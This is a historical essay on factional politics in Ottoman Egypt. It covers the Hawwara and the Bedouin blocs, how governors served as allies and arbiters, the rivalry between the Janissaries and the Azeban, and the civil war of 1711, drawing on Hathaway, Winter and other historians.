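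The Hawwara lived far from Cairo in the region that supplied most of its grain, and the Ottomans learned how hard it was to govern the south without them. One of their families, the Banu ʿUmar, ruled Upper Egypt as tax farmers for most of the sixteenth century and ran up enormous debts to the treasury. In 1576 the government replaced them with an officer, Süleyman Bey, and the first reports were so good that the sultan sent his congratulations. Süleyman asked for a fort at Jirja and a rotating force of a thousand soldiers. Then the Arabs revolted and revenue fell sharply. Süleyman put the revolt down and beheaded more than 150 Bedouin, but he too failed to pay what he owed, and he gave the same excuse the shaykhs had, that the Nile flood had not reached the fields. In 1579 Istanbul told the governor of Egypt to choose between two members of the Banu ʿUmar, both in exile on Rhodes. The family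 then ruled the south until 1610.

Beys governed from Jirja after that, and two of them, ʿAli Bey and Mehmed Bey, were leading Faqaris. But holding the post did not secure the southern tribes' loyalty. Arab horsemen helped ʿAli Bey in 1647, yet in 1659 they helped government troops defeat Mehmed Bey when he rebelled. Winter lists the Hawwara among the useful tribes in these wars, though he does not say which tribes fought in which war. From about 1660 the beys' control of the south weakened and the tribes grew stronger again.

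Cairo households had several reasons to court the Hawwara. Jirja was one of the two great prizes of Egyptian politics, but by the early eighteenth century its bey was governor mainly in name. The Hawwara shaykhs held the real power and interfered in the choice of bey. A bey they opposed would have had trouble collecting anything. The chiefs of Upper Egypt also sent shiploads of grain to their friends in Cairo. According to Hathaway, their leverage grew when the Ottomans tried to bring Jirja more directly under the fiscal administration, because the Hawwara could now tip the balance between the factions by backing a Faqari or a Qasimi for governor.

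This made the Hawwara a pivotal ally, one whose choice of side decides the winner even if it is small. But their influence was more certain in Jirja than in Cairo. In the civil war of 1711 they backed the Faqaris, who fared worse, while a neighbouring chief at Akhmim, whose interests clashed with theirs, backed the Qasimis. Some Hawwara had also enrolled, or claimed to have enrolled, in the Janissaries and the Azeban, and refused to pay their taxes for that reason.

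The Hawwara were never part of the Saʿd or the Haram, and they favoured Faqaris and Qasimis at different times. After the Faqari victory of 1730 they sheltered the last Qasimi beys, which later gave the rulers of Cairo a reason to destroy the power of the Hawwara chief Humam. While the feud lasted, though, they suffered nothing like the fate of ʿAbdurrahman Bey, the governor of Jirja who died for claiming both labels. Unlike a bey, who owed his post to Cairo and had to live among the factions, the Hawwara had their own land and horsemen, and a single chief whom the beys had to treat as an equal.

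### Whose feud came first?

The chroniclers who tell the origin legends place the quarrel between Saʿd and Haram before the one between Faqari and Qasimi. If they were right, the tribes brought their own feud to Cairo and the beys took sides in it.

The Haram certainly existed before the Qasimis. In 1471 the Mamluk sultan gave a chief of the Banu Baqar command over the Bedouin of Sharqiyya, and sent two commanders to arrest every member of the Banu Saʿd and the Banu Waʾil. The Saʿd then disappear from the record, and for the rest of the century the Haram's enemies were the Waʾil. The two fought so often that travel in Sharqiyya became almost impossible, and in June 1472 they reached the northern edge of Cairo, where they plundered shops and stole people's clothes. That feud wasn't permanent either, since in 1523 an Ottoman commander raised one army from both the Haram and the Waʾil to fight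 a revolt.

The Saʿd do not reappear until al-Shirbini's satire on peasant life in the later seventeenth century. Hathaway suggests that they spent the interval in southern Arabia, but she concedes that this cannot be verified, and Tuschscherer doubts it. She also reads al-Shirbini as treating the Saʿd and Haram as a familiar pair of oppressors who robbed the villagers and fought each other, which makes a late return less likely. The Saʿd may have stayed in Egypt and kept quiet, as she allows, or later Bedouin may have taken up the old name. Either way, no source shows a continuous feud between the Saʿd and Haram across the sixteenth century. Even Evliya Çelebi, who lived in Egypt in the 1670s and early 1680s, names a different tribe, the Juzzam, as the Haram's constant enemy.

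Most likely, the Delta tribes had long had feuds of their own, and the division of the countryside into two named halves developed alongside the factions. Hathaway suggests that the Haram always needed an opponent and that the Saʿd replaced the Waʾil in that role. She also thinks the beys may have given the blocs what unity they had. No Bedouin chief ever led the whole of either bloc, yet al-Damurdashi calls Hasan Agha Bilifya, a cavalry commander, shaykh of the Saʿd, and the Qasimi ʿIvaz Bey shaykh of the Haram. A bey could therefore recruit fighters from a tribe that already had a local enemy, and the tribe could bring the bey, with his soldiers and cannon, into its quarrel.

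### Tribes that did not fit

Hathaway writes that in the chronicles the Saʿd always side with the Faqaris and the Haram with the Qasimis. This seems right at the level of the blocs, but it fits less well with a phrase in one of the chronicles. In Doss's translation, the sentence that pairs Faqari with Saʿd and Qasimi with Haram also describes the two clans as "against the Arabs united". That may be a soldier's view, in which Bedouin were outsiders whichever side they took.

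Individual tribes were less predictable than the blocs. In 1699 ʿIvaz Bey, a Qasimi, led a thousand troops against the Banu Wafi, who belonged to neither bloc, and government forces killed the tribe's leader. Some years later another Qasimi, Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, was protecting the tribe.

The clearest exception is the Habayiba, a Saʿd clan whose story Winter tells in detail. They were excellent horsemen who lived at Dijwa, on the Nile in Qalyubiyya. After the Qasimi victory in 1711, the Faqari Qaytas Bey, who wanted revenge, encouraged Salim, a son of the clan's chief, Habib, to attack the grazing horses of Ismail Bey, son of ʿIvaz and the most powerful man in Cairo. Ismail destroyed Dijwa, and the Habayiba fled to Gaza, where Habib died.

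Salim then came back and asked for help from Abu Shanab, the aged head of the Qasimis, the faction his clan was supposed to oppose. Abu Shanab persuaded the Banu Wafi to let the Habayiba camp on their land in the west, and he fed the Habayiba from his own villages. When Abu Shanab died, they faced destitution. Tired of living like a nomad, Salim gave himself up to Ismail and begged for mercy. Ismail forgave him and let the clan go home, where it resumed guarding both banks of the Nile from Cairo's port to the sea. Salim later fought against Çerkes Mehmed, an enemy of both Ismail and the Faqaris.

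It is unclear why Abu Shanab helped him. Abu Shanab and Ismail belonged to the same faction but led different households, and the old chief may have wanted a grateful tribe of his own. Villagers were less free to help. While Salim was on the run, Ismail threatened to destroy any village that sheltered the clan, and the authorities impaled a village preacher whom they suspected of taking Salim in.

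## Ottoman governors as allies and as arbiters

Dhu'l-Faqar Bey obtained an order from the Ottoman governor against the Zayidiyya, which made the war on his rival's allies an act of the sultan's government. Both factions wanted such backing, but neither could secure it by taking the governorship. Baldwin, in *The Deposition of Defterdar Ahmed Pasha and the Rule of Law*, points out that local men captured the post in some other provinces but never in Egypt in the seventeenth or early eighteenth century. Each new governor was therefore an outsider whom the factions had to win over, put up with or remove.

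### What a governor could give

A governor often began his term by handing out posts. Defterdar Ahmed Pasha, whom the reforming grand vizier Köprülü Fazıl Ahmed Pasha sent to Cairo in December 1675, promoted his allies at once and put one of them at the head of the Müteferrika regiment. Grandees could also ask for posts for their friends. Hathaway's chapter in *The Cambridge History of Egypt*, citing al-Damurdashi's chronicle, describes how Hasan Agha Bilifya and his son-in-law Ismail Bey, the two leading Faqaris of the 1690s, persuaded the governor Husayn Pasha to give Jirja to their ally Mustafa Bey Kızlar.

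Tax farms also depended on the governor's goodwill, because he could replace the officials who registered the auction sales and kept the accounts. Ahmed Pasha dismissed the Jewish officials who had long held the senior financial posts. Baldwin thinks his motives were mixed. A militant religious movement then influential in Istanbul wanted Jews out of public office, and the officials had also helped the beys keep revenue that should have gone to the treasury or the holy cities. Ahmed Pasha replaced them with two men he trusted, one of whom was responsible for registering tax farms.

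A governor with enough force could take a bey's wealth. Kara Ibrahim Pasha, who brought 2,000 troops with him in 1670, arrested two leading beys, Yusuf and Kanʿan, for embezzling the tribute to Istanbul and the income of the holy cities' endowments. He sent them to Istanbul, and their property in Cairo was sold to cover the missing sums.

The governor also had legal powers. He and a judge presided over a court in the Citadel, the Diwan al-ʿAli, where the political elite seems to have settled many of its contracts and disputes. He could also outlaw a man or a whole tribe, as one governor did with the Zayidiyya. A faction that held such an order could hunt down its enemies as criminals.

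### What beys and soldiers could do to a governor

Because his term was so short, a governor depended on the beys for revenue and on the soldiers for order in Cairo. Living in the Citadel made him more dependent. Holt notes in *The beylicate in Ottoman Egypt during the seventeenth century* that governors of this period were largely restricted to the Citadel in practice, though not by law. The Janissaries and Azeban who guarded a governor there could turn on him.

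Holt's notes to his list of governors record four occasions between 1623 and 1676 on which local men refused or removed a governor and the sultan later confirmed the change by decree. In 1623 the beys refused to recognise the new governor, ʿAli Pasha, who never entered Cairo, and his predecessor returned for a second term. In 1631 they removed Musa Pasha, who had had a bey named Qaytas killed. They removed Maqsud Pasha on 1 March 1644, about seven weeks before the date usually given for his dismissal by the sultan. Ahmed Pasha was removed in February 1676 and formally dismissed in May.

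Ahmed Pasha's fall is unusually well documented. He wanted to strike men who did no real soldiering off the regimental payrolls, and to tax houses and shops. Many soldiers were also merchants or artisans, so they stood to lose pay and tax exemptions and to owe more tax on their businesses. The beys had lost their friends in the financial offices. Soldiers from all seven regiments gathered in the square below the Citadel and demanded that the governor step down. They beheaded a treasury official whom they suspected of promoting the reforms. When the governor held out, they entered the Citadel and held him under arrest in a local notable's house. According to one chronicler, they also made him sign an order appointing Ramadan Bey, one of the leading beys, as acting governor.

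The soldiers then sent a delegation to Istanbul with a petition that declared their loyalty to the sultan and blamed the governor for breaking the unwritten contract between the dynasty and its troops. The grand vizier was unimpressed, and the government exiled the delegation's two leaders to the island of Lemnos. But it also gave the soldiers the new governor they wanted, transferring ʿAbdurrahman Pasha, the governor of Baghdad, to Cairo. Neither side wanted an open break. The soldiers never proposed to do without a governor, and the sultan's ministers did not try to force Ahmed Pasha back on them.

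Seventeen days after the deposition, and before a reply from Istanbul could have arrived, five beys and a large group of officers went to court. They claimed that by Egypt's ancient custom nobody could meet the governor unless the translator, the head of the Müteferrika and the second officer of the Çavuşan were present. All three were among the plaintiffs. They accused five men of repeatedly seeing the governor alone and asked the court to banish them. Ramadan Bey, whom the soldiers had just installed, presided alongside the judge, so the hearing was hardly impartial.

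Baldwin takes the case as evidence that the soldiers believed the law limited a governor's authority. The case also suggests how valuable a governor was as an ally, since the plaintiffs had just shown that they could depose one but still feared what someone else might get from his successor in a private conversation.

### Ridvan Bey and ʿAli Bey, 1631–56

After the beys removed the governor, Musa Pasha, in 1631, the Ottoman government supported the Faqari leaders Ridvan Bey, the new pilgrimage commander, and ʿAli Bey of Jirja, according to Hathaway's chapter in *The Cambridge History of Egypt*. She does not explain why the government favoured two beys so soon after the removal. One likely reason is that it needed a bey to lead the pilgrimage caravan to Mecca.

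The government's support did not last, but Murad IV and some governors tried to remove Ridvan and failed. About a dozen governors served during his twenty-five years in the post. A governor who opposed him had a few years at most to find allies, and would have needed another bey who could manage the Bedouin along the route.

In the 1640s Qansuh and Memi Beys tried to break this hold. They claimed both the pilgrimage command and the treasury, so they too wanted more than a fair share of the offices. Ridvan and ʿAli defeated them in 1647. This must also have weakened the government's position, because a sultan or governor who wanted to remove Ridvan now had no strong rival to support. Ridvan kept his post until he died nine years later.

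### The revolt at Jirja and the Bosnian leader

Ridvan left no sons when he died in 1656, but the Faqaris still held Jirja through Mehmed Bey until he rebelled. The governor whose army defeated him in 1659, also called Mehmed, became known locally as Gazi, a title for a victorious warrior. But the governor left office in 1660 and went to prison.

There is some evidence that Istanbul intervened directly in the next stage. Hathaway suggests that the government may have sent Ahmed Bey Bushnaq and his fellow Bosnians into the Qasimi faction in response to the revolt. Ahmed received the pilgrimage command and gave the Qasimis the dominance that the Faqaris had enjoyed. Part of Hathaway's evidence for the group's origin is that Turkish chronicles call Ahmed, his brother Shaʿban and Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab *Yeni Kapılı*, "of the New Gate", which she takes to mean a quarter of Istanbul near the palace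 of the sultan's mother. She acknowledges that Cairo's Citadel also had a New Gate, though no Arabic chronicle uses that gate as a surname. The Istanbul reading is more likely, but it is weak evidence that the government planned the move.

The beys' violence in the battles of 1660 and the massacre of Faqari prisoners alarmed the Ottoman court, which had Ahmed executed. Historians usually date the execution to 1662. His faction survived, and Abu Shanab, one of its members, remained one of the most powerful men in Egypt until his death in 1718.

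The beys as a group never fully recovered the position they had held under Ridvan. The fighting had killed many of them, while new troops from the capital and displaced mercenaries were joining the regiments. From the 1660s the grand viziers of the Köprülü family encouraged regimental officers at the beys' expense. When Kara Ibrahim Pasha took the supervision of the holy cities' endowments from the beys, he gave it to officers of the Janissaries and the Azeban. According to Baldwin, he chose men who were close to him and had no local following.

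### Did Istanbul divide in order to rule?

Between 1631 and 1662 the Ottoman government backed the Faqaris, turned against them, promoted a Qasimi and then killed him. These reversals could suggest that the sultan's ministers preserved both factions so that neither could threaten Ottoman rule, but they don't prove it.

There is good evidence for some such policy. Hathaway finds that the government tried to divide the two great offices in Cairo between the factions, and that it seems to have preferred a Faqari pilgrimage commander and a Qasimi treasurer. When one faction took too much, the government moved its support to the other. It did something similar in the 1690s. In 1691 Ibrahim Bey, the son of an earlier Dhu'l-Faqar Bey, replaced Abu Shanab as pilgrimage commander while another Faqari remained treasurer, so the usual division lapsed. Ibrahim then plotted with the governor to assassinate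 Abu Shanab. When the plot failed, Istanbul appointed a new governor who favoured Abu Shanab.

But in the same episode a governor acted as a partisan, conspiring to destroy one of the two sides he was supposed to be balancing. A governor who expected to leave within three years had little reason to care about the balance ten years later. For comparison, Hathaway mentions Shah ʿAbbas of Iran, who encouraged the rivalry between the Haydaris and the Niʿmatis. He reigned for more than forty years and could pursue such a policy himself. In Egypt any long-term plan had to come from Istanbul and be carried out by a series of short-term governors.

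The timing also counts against a careful plan. Ridvan and ʿAli dominated the province for two decades, long after the sultan had turned against Ridvan, and the government found an effective counterweight only after both men were dead. Hathaway herself writes that the government could only react to a monopoly by changing sides. Each change also has a simpler explanation, since Mehmed Bey had rebelled, Ahmed Bey had presided over a massacre, and even a government with no interest in factions would have acted against both.

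It is uncertain whether officials in Istanbul thought in terms of two factions. The central documents do not mention the factions until the 1720s, but this is only weak evidence that officials did not think this way, since an order concerning a bey needed only his name and post, and Evliya Çelebi knew of the factions decades earlier. Still, much of the case for alternating support rests on labels that later chroniclers gave to the beys. Hathaway calls Qansuh and Memi "presumed" Qasimis. If the government promoted Ahmed Bey because he was a reliable man from the capital, the promotion helped the Qasimis but may not have been meant to.

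People in the capital also had differing interests. The chief black eunuchs of the sultan's harem supervised the endowments of Mecca and Medina while in office, and from 1644 the government routinely exiled them to Egypt when they lost their posts. They prepared for exile by acquiring property and clients there. One of them, Yusuf Agha, seems to have helped the Faqaris dominate in the 1680s and 1690s, and his agent was Mustafa Bey Kızlar, for whom the Faqari leaders obtained Jirja. A polemicist of the time complained that every one of the eunuchs was connected to a bey of Egypt. A minister who wanted to restrain the Faqaris might have had to overrule a powerful colleague who profited from them.

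Local leaders had their own reasons to keep a balance. Hasan Agha Bilifya, though a Faqari, took care to stay on working terms with the Qasimis, especially Abu Shanab. Ibrahim Bey's attempt at Faqari supremacy in the 1690s threatened this arrangement as much as the government's. After Hasan Agha died in 1704, his son-in-law shared power with Abu Shanab.

The evidence suggests that Istanbul preferred to see the great offices divided and often backed the rivals of whoever had become too strong. There is no sign that it created the two factions, and it could not control them reliably. Its influence was greatest when it had a strong rival to back, such as Ahmed Bey in the late 1650s, and the governor could then be a pivotal ally. He had no such influence after 1647, when Ridvan had beaten his challengers, or in 1676, when Ahmed Pasha threatened beys and soldiers together and so had nobody left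 to use against them.

### Governors after the feud

By the mid-eighteenth century the Qazdağlı household dominated Egypt, and a governor no longer had two comparable blocs to choose between. *Ottoman Egypt in the mid eighteenth century* (Engel, 2017) describes governors on short terms who faced beys with more money and political power than before. The beys held the pilgrimage command and the headship of Cairo (*şeyhülbeled*), and tried to direct the province's revenue to their own households. Soldiers or beys forced out about half a dozen governors between 1739 and 1768, a faster rate than in the seventeenth century.

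Engel attributes the governors' weakness to the empire's decentralised administration. But the empire was already decentralised in Ridvan's time, when governors also served short terms and relied on local men. The disappearance of a second faction probably explains some of the difference, because a household gains less from a governor's signature when it has no serious competitor for it.

Even so, the beys did not set up an autonomous government in the eighteenth century, and the Ottomans soon ended the one major revolt, ʿAli Bey al-Kabir's of 1768–1772. Studies of provincial notables elsewhere, which Engel discusses, suggest that the Ottoman government did not treat every act of defiance as rebellion. It forgave some defiant notables and gave them official posts. The soldiers of 1676 had relied on the same tolerance when they locked up the sultan's governor and wrote to the sultan for another.

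## The regiments and the civil war of 1711

All seven regiments had stood together against the governor in 1676. In 1711 most of the men in six of them went to war with the seventh, the Janissaries. The soldiers had offices, incomes and quarrels of their own, so a faction that allied with a regiment also took on that regiment's enemies. That spring the soldiers' quarrel and the beys' feud merged into a single war, and the governor and tribal horsemen from Upper Egypt also took sides.

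### Why six regiments resented the seventh

In a report of 1692, which Winter summarises, the French consul de Maillet estimated that Egypt had 12,000 salaried soldiers. He considered the Janissaries by far the largest, strongest and richest corps. A list of 2,000 soldiers picked for a foreign campaign in 1675–77 also suggests that the Janissaries were the largest corps. It includes 847 Janissaries, 259 Azeban and 326 men from the three cavalry corps combined, though a list for one campaign is a rough guide to the whole garrison.

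The Janissaries policed Cairo, and their nominal commander, the agha, was the city's chief of police. Foreign consuls often complained about him. One consul, de Maillet, reported that even the governor could not execute a Janissary without the consent of the *kâhya*, the corps's real commander, and that a bey who feared for his life went to the Janissaries for protection.

Civilians were willing to pay for this kind of safety. Many local men bought places in the Janissaries or the Azeban but never saw combat. The soldiers called these members *yoldaş*, "comrades". Most of Egypt's rich merchants either belonged to one of the two corps or had its protection. The two corps also levied protection money on Cairo's merchants and craftsmen and on Bedouin in the provinces, as Daniel Crecelius explains in *The Cambridge History of Egypt*. A corps that protected its clients well could attract more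 of them and grow richer and stronger.

The smaller corps could not compete with the Janissaries and the Azeban. Evliya Çelebi noticed in the 1670s that men were leaving the Müteferrika and the Çavuşan for these two infantry corps, although the corps they left had officially paid much more. The infantry corps had also taken over the Müteferrika's old right to tax public entertainments.

The Azeban were the Janissaries' chief rivals because they drew on the same sources of income but had a smaller share. The Janissaries also had the better site for their barracks, on the broad, flat ground at the top of the Citadel next to the governor's quarters, while the Azeban were at the foot of the hill. The other five corps had little to lose by joining the Azeban against the richest regiment. In 1710 the Janissaries were in dispute with all six other corps, and the Cairo mint moved out of their barracks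 to the courtyard of the governor's council.

### How the Janissaries split in the 1690s

Because the regiment was so rich, Janissaries also fought each other for control of it. Küçük Mehmed, who first seized control of the corps in 1676, was only an *odabaşı*, or barracks chief, but the post gave him a following among the men who lived under his command. He opposed the senior officers, who benefited most from the protection levies, and they expelled him in 1680 and again in 1686. At one point he served in the Azeban as a bodyguard to their *kâhya*, so a man expelled from one corps could find a place in its rival.

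He got back in with the help of Ibrahim Bey, the Faqari who became pilgrimage commander in 1691 and wanted his own side to control the Janissaries. According to Hathaway's chapter in the same *Cambridge History*, Qasimi officers had controlled the corps until then. Ibrahim got rid of three of them. An assassin killed the *kâhya*, Khalil, and the other two, Rajab and the chief scribe Salim, were made beys. The promotions weakened them, because a new bey had to leave his regiment and beys had little power at the time.

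Küçük Mehmed then returned and banished the senior officer Mustafa al-Qazdağlı to Arabia. In Winter's account, he was master of Cairo for the last two and a half years of his life. He forced down the price of wheat against the grain speculators and abolished the protection levies. Chroniclers made him a hero of the common people, but Hathaway is sceptical because people told the same stories about other popular figures, including a governor. An imperial order of 1696 records that he owed Salim 3,000 gold pieces, and he also owed money to two more Janissary officers and two customs officials. These debts suggest that he had private reasons for choosing some of his enemies, but they do not prove that he invented his concern for the poor.

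In 1694 Hasan Agha Bilifya persuaded Ibrahim Bey to let Mustafa al-Qazdağlı come home. Soon afterwards one of Mustafa's clients assassinated Küçük Mehmed. Hasan Agha and Ibrahim Bey were both Faqaris but had backed opposite sides in a struggle between junior and senior officers.

Winter writes that the Azeban were traditionally Qasimi and that most Janissaries were Faqari. The Azeban's tie was fairly old, since they had joined the Qasimi beys and the governor against the Faqaris in 1660. But if Hathaway is right that Qasimis ran the Janissaries until Ibrahim Bey's intervention, the Janissaries' alliance with the Faqaris was only about twenty years old when the war began in 1711.

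### Jirja and Ifranj Ahmed

After Hasan Agha died in 1704, nobody kept the peace between the factions and the regiments as well as he had. In 1708 a Faqari bey, Muhammad Bey "the Elder", lost the governorship of Jirja to another Faqari, Muhammad Bey Qatamish, "the Younger". The Younger was a mamluk of Qaytas Bey, a leading Faqari, while Ayyub Bey, the faction's most powerful chief, supported the Elder. Jirja was too rich for either side to give up, and the Faqari beys split into two camps.

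Meanwhile another barracks chief, Ifranj Ahmed, whose nickname means "the European", was causing trouble among the Janissaries. Eight Janissary officers, with support from the Azeban, tried to remove him by forcing him to accept the rank of bey, as Ibrahim Bey had done to Rajab and Salim. But Ahmed gave up the higher rank and got his old post back, which suggests that a Janissary barracks chief had better prospects than many beys.

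Winter argues that Ifranj Ahmed was only an excuse for the war and that its main cause was the other regiments' resentment of the Janissaries' privileges and profits. Crecelius puts more weight on the quarrel over Jirja, which merged with the conflict between junior and senior Janissary officers. The two accounts are compatible and explain different things. Winter's account, which the dispute of 1710 supports, explains why most of the other six corps ended up on the same side. The quarrel over Jirja explains why a leading Faqari fought for the Qasimis, and the officers' conflict helps to explain why hundreds of Janissaries fought against their own regiment.

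### The war, March to June 1711

By March 1711 there were two armed camps. Most of the Janissaries supported Ifranj Ahmed, as did the governor, most of the Faqari beys with their households, and some men from the other regiments. The Faqari governor of Upper Egypt, Muhammad Bey (very probably the Elder), came to Cairo with Hawwara horsemen. Almost all the Azeban fought on the other side, with most of the other regiments, the Qasimi beys, Qaytas Bey and 600 Janissaries who had deserted their corps.

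Winter gives a number for only one contingent, the 600 deserters. If Janissaries made up the same share of de Maillet's 12,000 soldiers as of the campaign list, there were about 5,000 of them, and about one in eight deserted. This is a guess, and many of the 5,000 would have been merchants who never fought, so the deserters may have been a larger share of the real soldiers.

The Hawwara had their own reasons to come. They had an interest in who governed Jirja, and according to Crecelius they were particularly close to the Janissaries. They bought positions in the garrison and became clients of its officers, who protected them in return. Their rival, the chief at Akhmim, sided with the Qasimis, which linked a quarrel in the south to the war in Cairo.

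The governor may have joined for practical reasons. He lived beside the Janissary barracks and would have found it hard to oppose the corps. Money was probably another reason. When a bey or officer died or fell from power, his successor paid the governor a fee, the *hulwan*, for the vacant post or tax farm. These fees could be large. In 1728 a new governor, Bakir Pasha, refused to clear the accounts of his predecessor, who claimed to have only 275 purses left after seven years in office. Bakir answered that forty beys and a dozen senior officers had been killed in that time. An earlier governor had 2,000 purses left after only two years, even though he had spent 900 on a feast. But a governor could profit from the defeat of either faction, so the fees explain his interest in the fighting better than his choice of side.

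The chief judge, another appointee from Istanbul, had no troops, and Winter names no judge on either side. But judges and religious scholars could give a faction's actions a lawful form. A judge had sat beside the soldiers' acting governor in 1676, and in 1724, after Çerkes Mehmed Bey forced a governor out, leading scholars and Sufis signed the petition against him along with men from every regiment. In 1711 the Azeban and the Qasimis were fighting a camp that included the sultan's governor, so they would have needed similar support to justify themselves to Istanbul, whether or not they got it.

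The fighting lasted from March to June, in and around Cairo, and included a bombardment of the Citadel. The Qasimi leader ʿIvaz Bey was killed, but the Qasimis and the Azeban won. Winter gives no total for the dead. Ayyub Bey and Muhammad Bey left for Istanbul, where they could seek refuge more easily than most defeated rebels because they had fought on the side of the sultan's governor. (Winter calls the two beys Qasimis at this point, evidently by mistake, since he has just described both as Faqaris.) Ifranj Ahmed tried to escape and died on 22 June.

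The war has several names. Raymond (1966), in *Une «révolution» au Caire sous les Mamelouks, la crise de 1123/1711*, puts "revolution" in quotation marks. (The year 1123 of the Islamic calendar fell mostly in 1711.) Others call it the "Great Insurrection" or the "Great Sedition". The historian Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid Marsot describes it as, in effect, a civil war among the elite. This seems the best description, because the parties fought over posts and revenues and there is no sign that any of them wanted to end the sultan's rule.

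### An Azeban officer's version

The chronicle of Ahmed Kâhya al-Damurdashi, an officer of the Azeban, describes Ifranj Ahmed's death. Executed Today, a blog about historical executions, quotes the passage from the English translation by Crecelius and ʿAbd al-Wahhab Bakr. Ifranj Ahmed and a companion fled through the Mahjar Gate, but their pursuers caught them near a guard post and began dragging them to the Azeban barracks. On the way, one of the captors felled Ifranj Ahmed with a blow to the neck, cut off his head and carried it to the barracks, where the senior officers rewarded him.

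The blog presents this as an execution, and Winter says only that Ahmed was captured and put to death. Al-Damurdashi describes something closer to the killing of a prisoner in the street, for which the Azeban officers then paid, and mentions no trial or judge's order.

Al-Damurdashi's position probably affects his account. He knew the Azeban from inside, and his surname almost certainly refers to a Sufi order with close ties to the regiment. In this passage he takes it for granted that an enemy should be brought to the Azeban barracks, and he reports the reward without asking whether a captive should have died. He also wrote more than forty years after the event. His account is therefore good evidence of how the Azeban remembered their victory, but weaker evidence of the Janissaries' reasons for fighting.

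### What the victory changed

ʿIvaz Bey's sixteen-year-old son Ismail became the leader of the Qasimis. Winter says that ʿIvaz Bey's death perpetuated the feud, and that afterwards each faction increasingly aimed to annihilate the other. The winning coalition soon broke up. Qaytas Bey, who had fought beside the Qasimis, later set the Habayiba Bedouin on Ismail's horses, and the Qasimis split in the 1720s.

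Some Faqaris kept their income after the victory. In 1712 Ismail, the Qasimi leader, quarrelled with Dhu'l-Faqar, a Faqari client of the Bilifya household, over the revenue of a village in al-Bahnasa. Hasan al-Jalfi, a *kâhya* of the Azeban, one of the victorious regiments, arranged a compromise that left Dhu'l-Faqar half of the revenue for as long as Hasan lived. Dhu'l-Faqar later became a bey and had Ismail killed.

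The Azeban seem to have gained a good deal. A list of 3,000 soldiers for another campaign, in 1737–38, includes 847 Azeban and 1,263 Janissaries, or about one and a half Janissaries for every Azeban, compared with more than three in the 1670s. Recruitment for a particular campaign could account for some of the change. Not all of the Azeban had fought for the winners, however. An imperial order of 1715 names seven rebels who fled Egypt after the war, including a follower of Hasan al-Jalfi.

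Winter sees the war as the start of the regiments' decline and of the beys' return to dominance, which lasted until 1798. This is right in the long run, but the change took decades. The 1675–77 list shows no Janissary *odabaşı* with followers, while the later list shows twenty-four of them with a total of 126 followers. In the 1740s the most powerful man in Egypt was a Janissary officer of the Qazdağlı household. The corps could no longer act as one body against the other six regiments, but its officers remained powerful as heads of households.

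Ottoman governors still had some real authority in Egypt after Ifranj Ahmed's death, although Executed Today says that authority ended with it. Winter describes the governors as central figures in Cairo's violent politics for the first thirty years of the eighteenth century. In about 1727 Dhu'l-Faqar still wanted a governor's order against the Zayidiyya.

### Did mamluks fight non-mamluks?

In 1711 the beys of both factions brought their households into the fighting. Hathaway has shown that these households included both mamluks and free-born men, so the two sides were not divided into mamluks and non-mamluks.

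The two rival regiments also each included both mamluks and non-mamluks. A count based on the 1675–77 list finds 443 mamluks and 370 non-mamluks among the Janissaries, and 113 mamluks and 134 non-mamluks among the Azeban. The figures are a generation older than the war and leave some men unclassified. But mamluks were a large part of each corps, so men on both sides were fighting mamluks as well as free-born men.

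Soldiers did sometimes divide by origin, but the division was between Turkish-speakers and Arabic-speakers. In 1647 ʿAli Bey of Jirja, Ridvan Bey's ally, had it proclaimed that all men of Arab origin in the regiments must sell their positions. The Müteferrika and the Çavuşan complied. The Janissaries and the Azeban refused, and their officers asked who would fight the sultan's wars if the Arabs left, since most of the Janissaries turned out to be Arabs. ʿAli Bey had mamluks of his own, but he offered to replace the Arabs with his free-born Turkish musketeers, secretly hoping to take over the Citadel this way. The army united against him and forced him to return to Jirja. At about the same time, however, a Janissary called Bayram got Arabs expelled from his corps.

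A separate riot broke out in 1711 at Bab Zuwayla, one of Cairo's gates, between Anatolian soldiers and local Sufis. Hathaway considers the dispute religious, because the soldiers had been reading a tract by a puritan preacher whose followers had been attacking Sufi practices in the Ottoman heartland. Some historians have instead read the riot as a clash between Turks and Egyptians, because one chronicler sneered at the soldiers as Turks who could not tell *m* from *n*. Hathaway takes that insult as mockery of a provincial accent. On either reading, the riot had nothing to do with whether a man had been a slave.

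The participants in the civil war, their motives and the results are listed below. "Probably" marks a motive inferred from the participant's position.

| Participant | Side | Its own motive | What it gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifranj Ahmed and most Janissaries | Faqari | To keep his post and the corps' privileges | He was killed; the corps lost its dominance over the other six |
| 600 Janissary deserters | Qasimi | Probably opposition to Ifranj Ahmed | They were rid of him, but their regiment was weaker |
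| Azeban | Qasimi (almost all) | To reduce the Janissaries' wealth and privileges | They defeated their main rival and later supplied a larger share of the troops |
| The other five regiments | Mostly Qasimi | Resentment of the Janissaries' profits | They humbled the Janissaries; the beys later overshadowed all the regiments |
| Ayyub Bey and most Faqari beys | Faqari | Leadership of the faction and control of Jirja | They lost the war; Ayyub Bey left for Istanbul |
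| Muhammad Bey, governor of Upper Egypt | Faqari | Probably to hold Jirja against Qaytas Bey's mamluk | He left for Istanbul |
| Qaytas Bey, a Faqari | Qasimi | His quarrel with Ayyub Bey | His rival left Egypt; he later turned against the Qasimi leader |
| ʿIvaz Bey and the Qasimi beys | Qasimi | To defeat the Faqaris | They won the war, but ʿIvaz Bey was killed |
| The Ottoman governor | Faqari | Probably the Janissaries' nearness and the fees from vacant posts | His side lost; the army removed later governors more often |
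| Hawwara of Upper Egypt | Faqari | Probably influence over Jirja and ties to the Janissaries | Their allies lost, but they kept their land and power in the south |
| Chief of Akhmim | Qasimi | Rivalry with the Hawwara | His allies won in Cairo, but the Hawwara remained strong in the south |

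## How the two-faction system ended

The Qasimis won the war of 1711, but by 1730 the Faqaris had killed or driven out nearly all of them. The Qasimis brought much of this on themselves, because one of their two leading households helped a Faqari chief kill the head of the other.

### The Qasimis divide

ʿIvaz Bey's death in the war left the Qasimis to his young son Ismail. According to Crecelius's chapter in *The Cambridge History of Egypt*, Qaytas Bey, a Faqari who had fought on the Qasimi side, took charge of the Qasimi beys. In 1714 a new governor, ʿAbidin Pasha, surprised Qaytas at a conference and executed him on orders from Istanbul. The Ottomans then tried once more to divide the great offices between the factions, but Qaytas's death helped the Qasimis most, and nine of them became beys.

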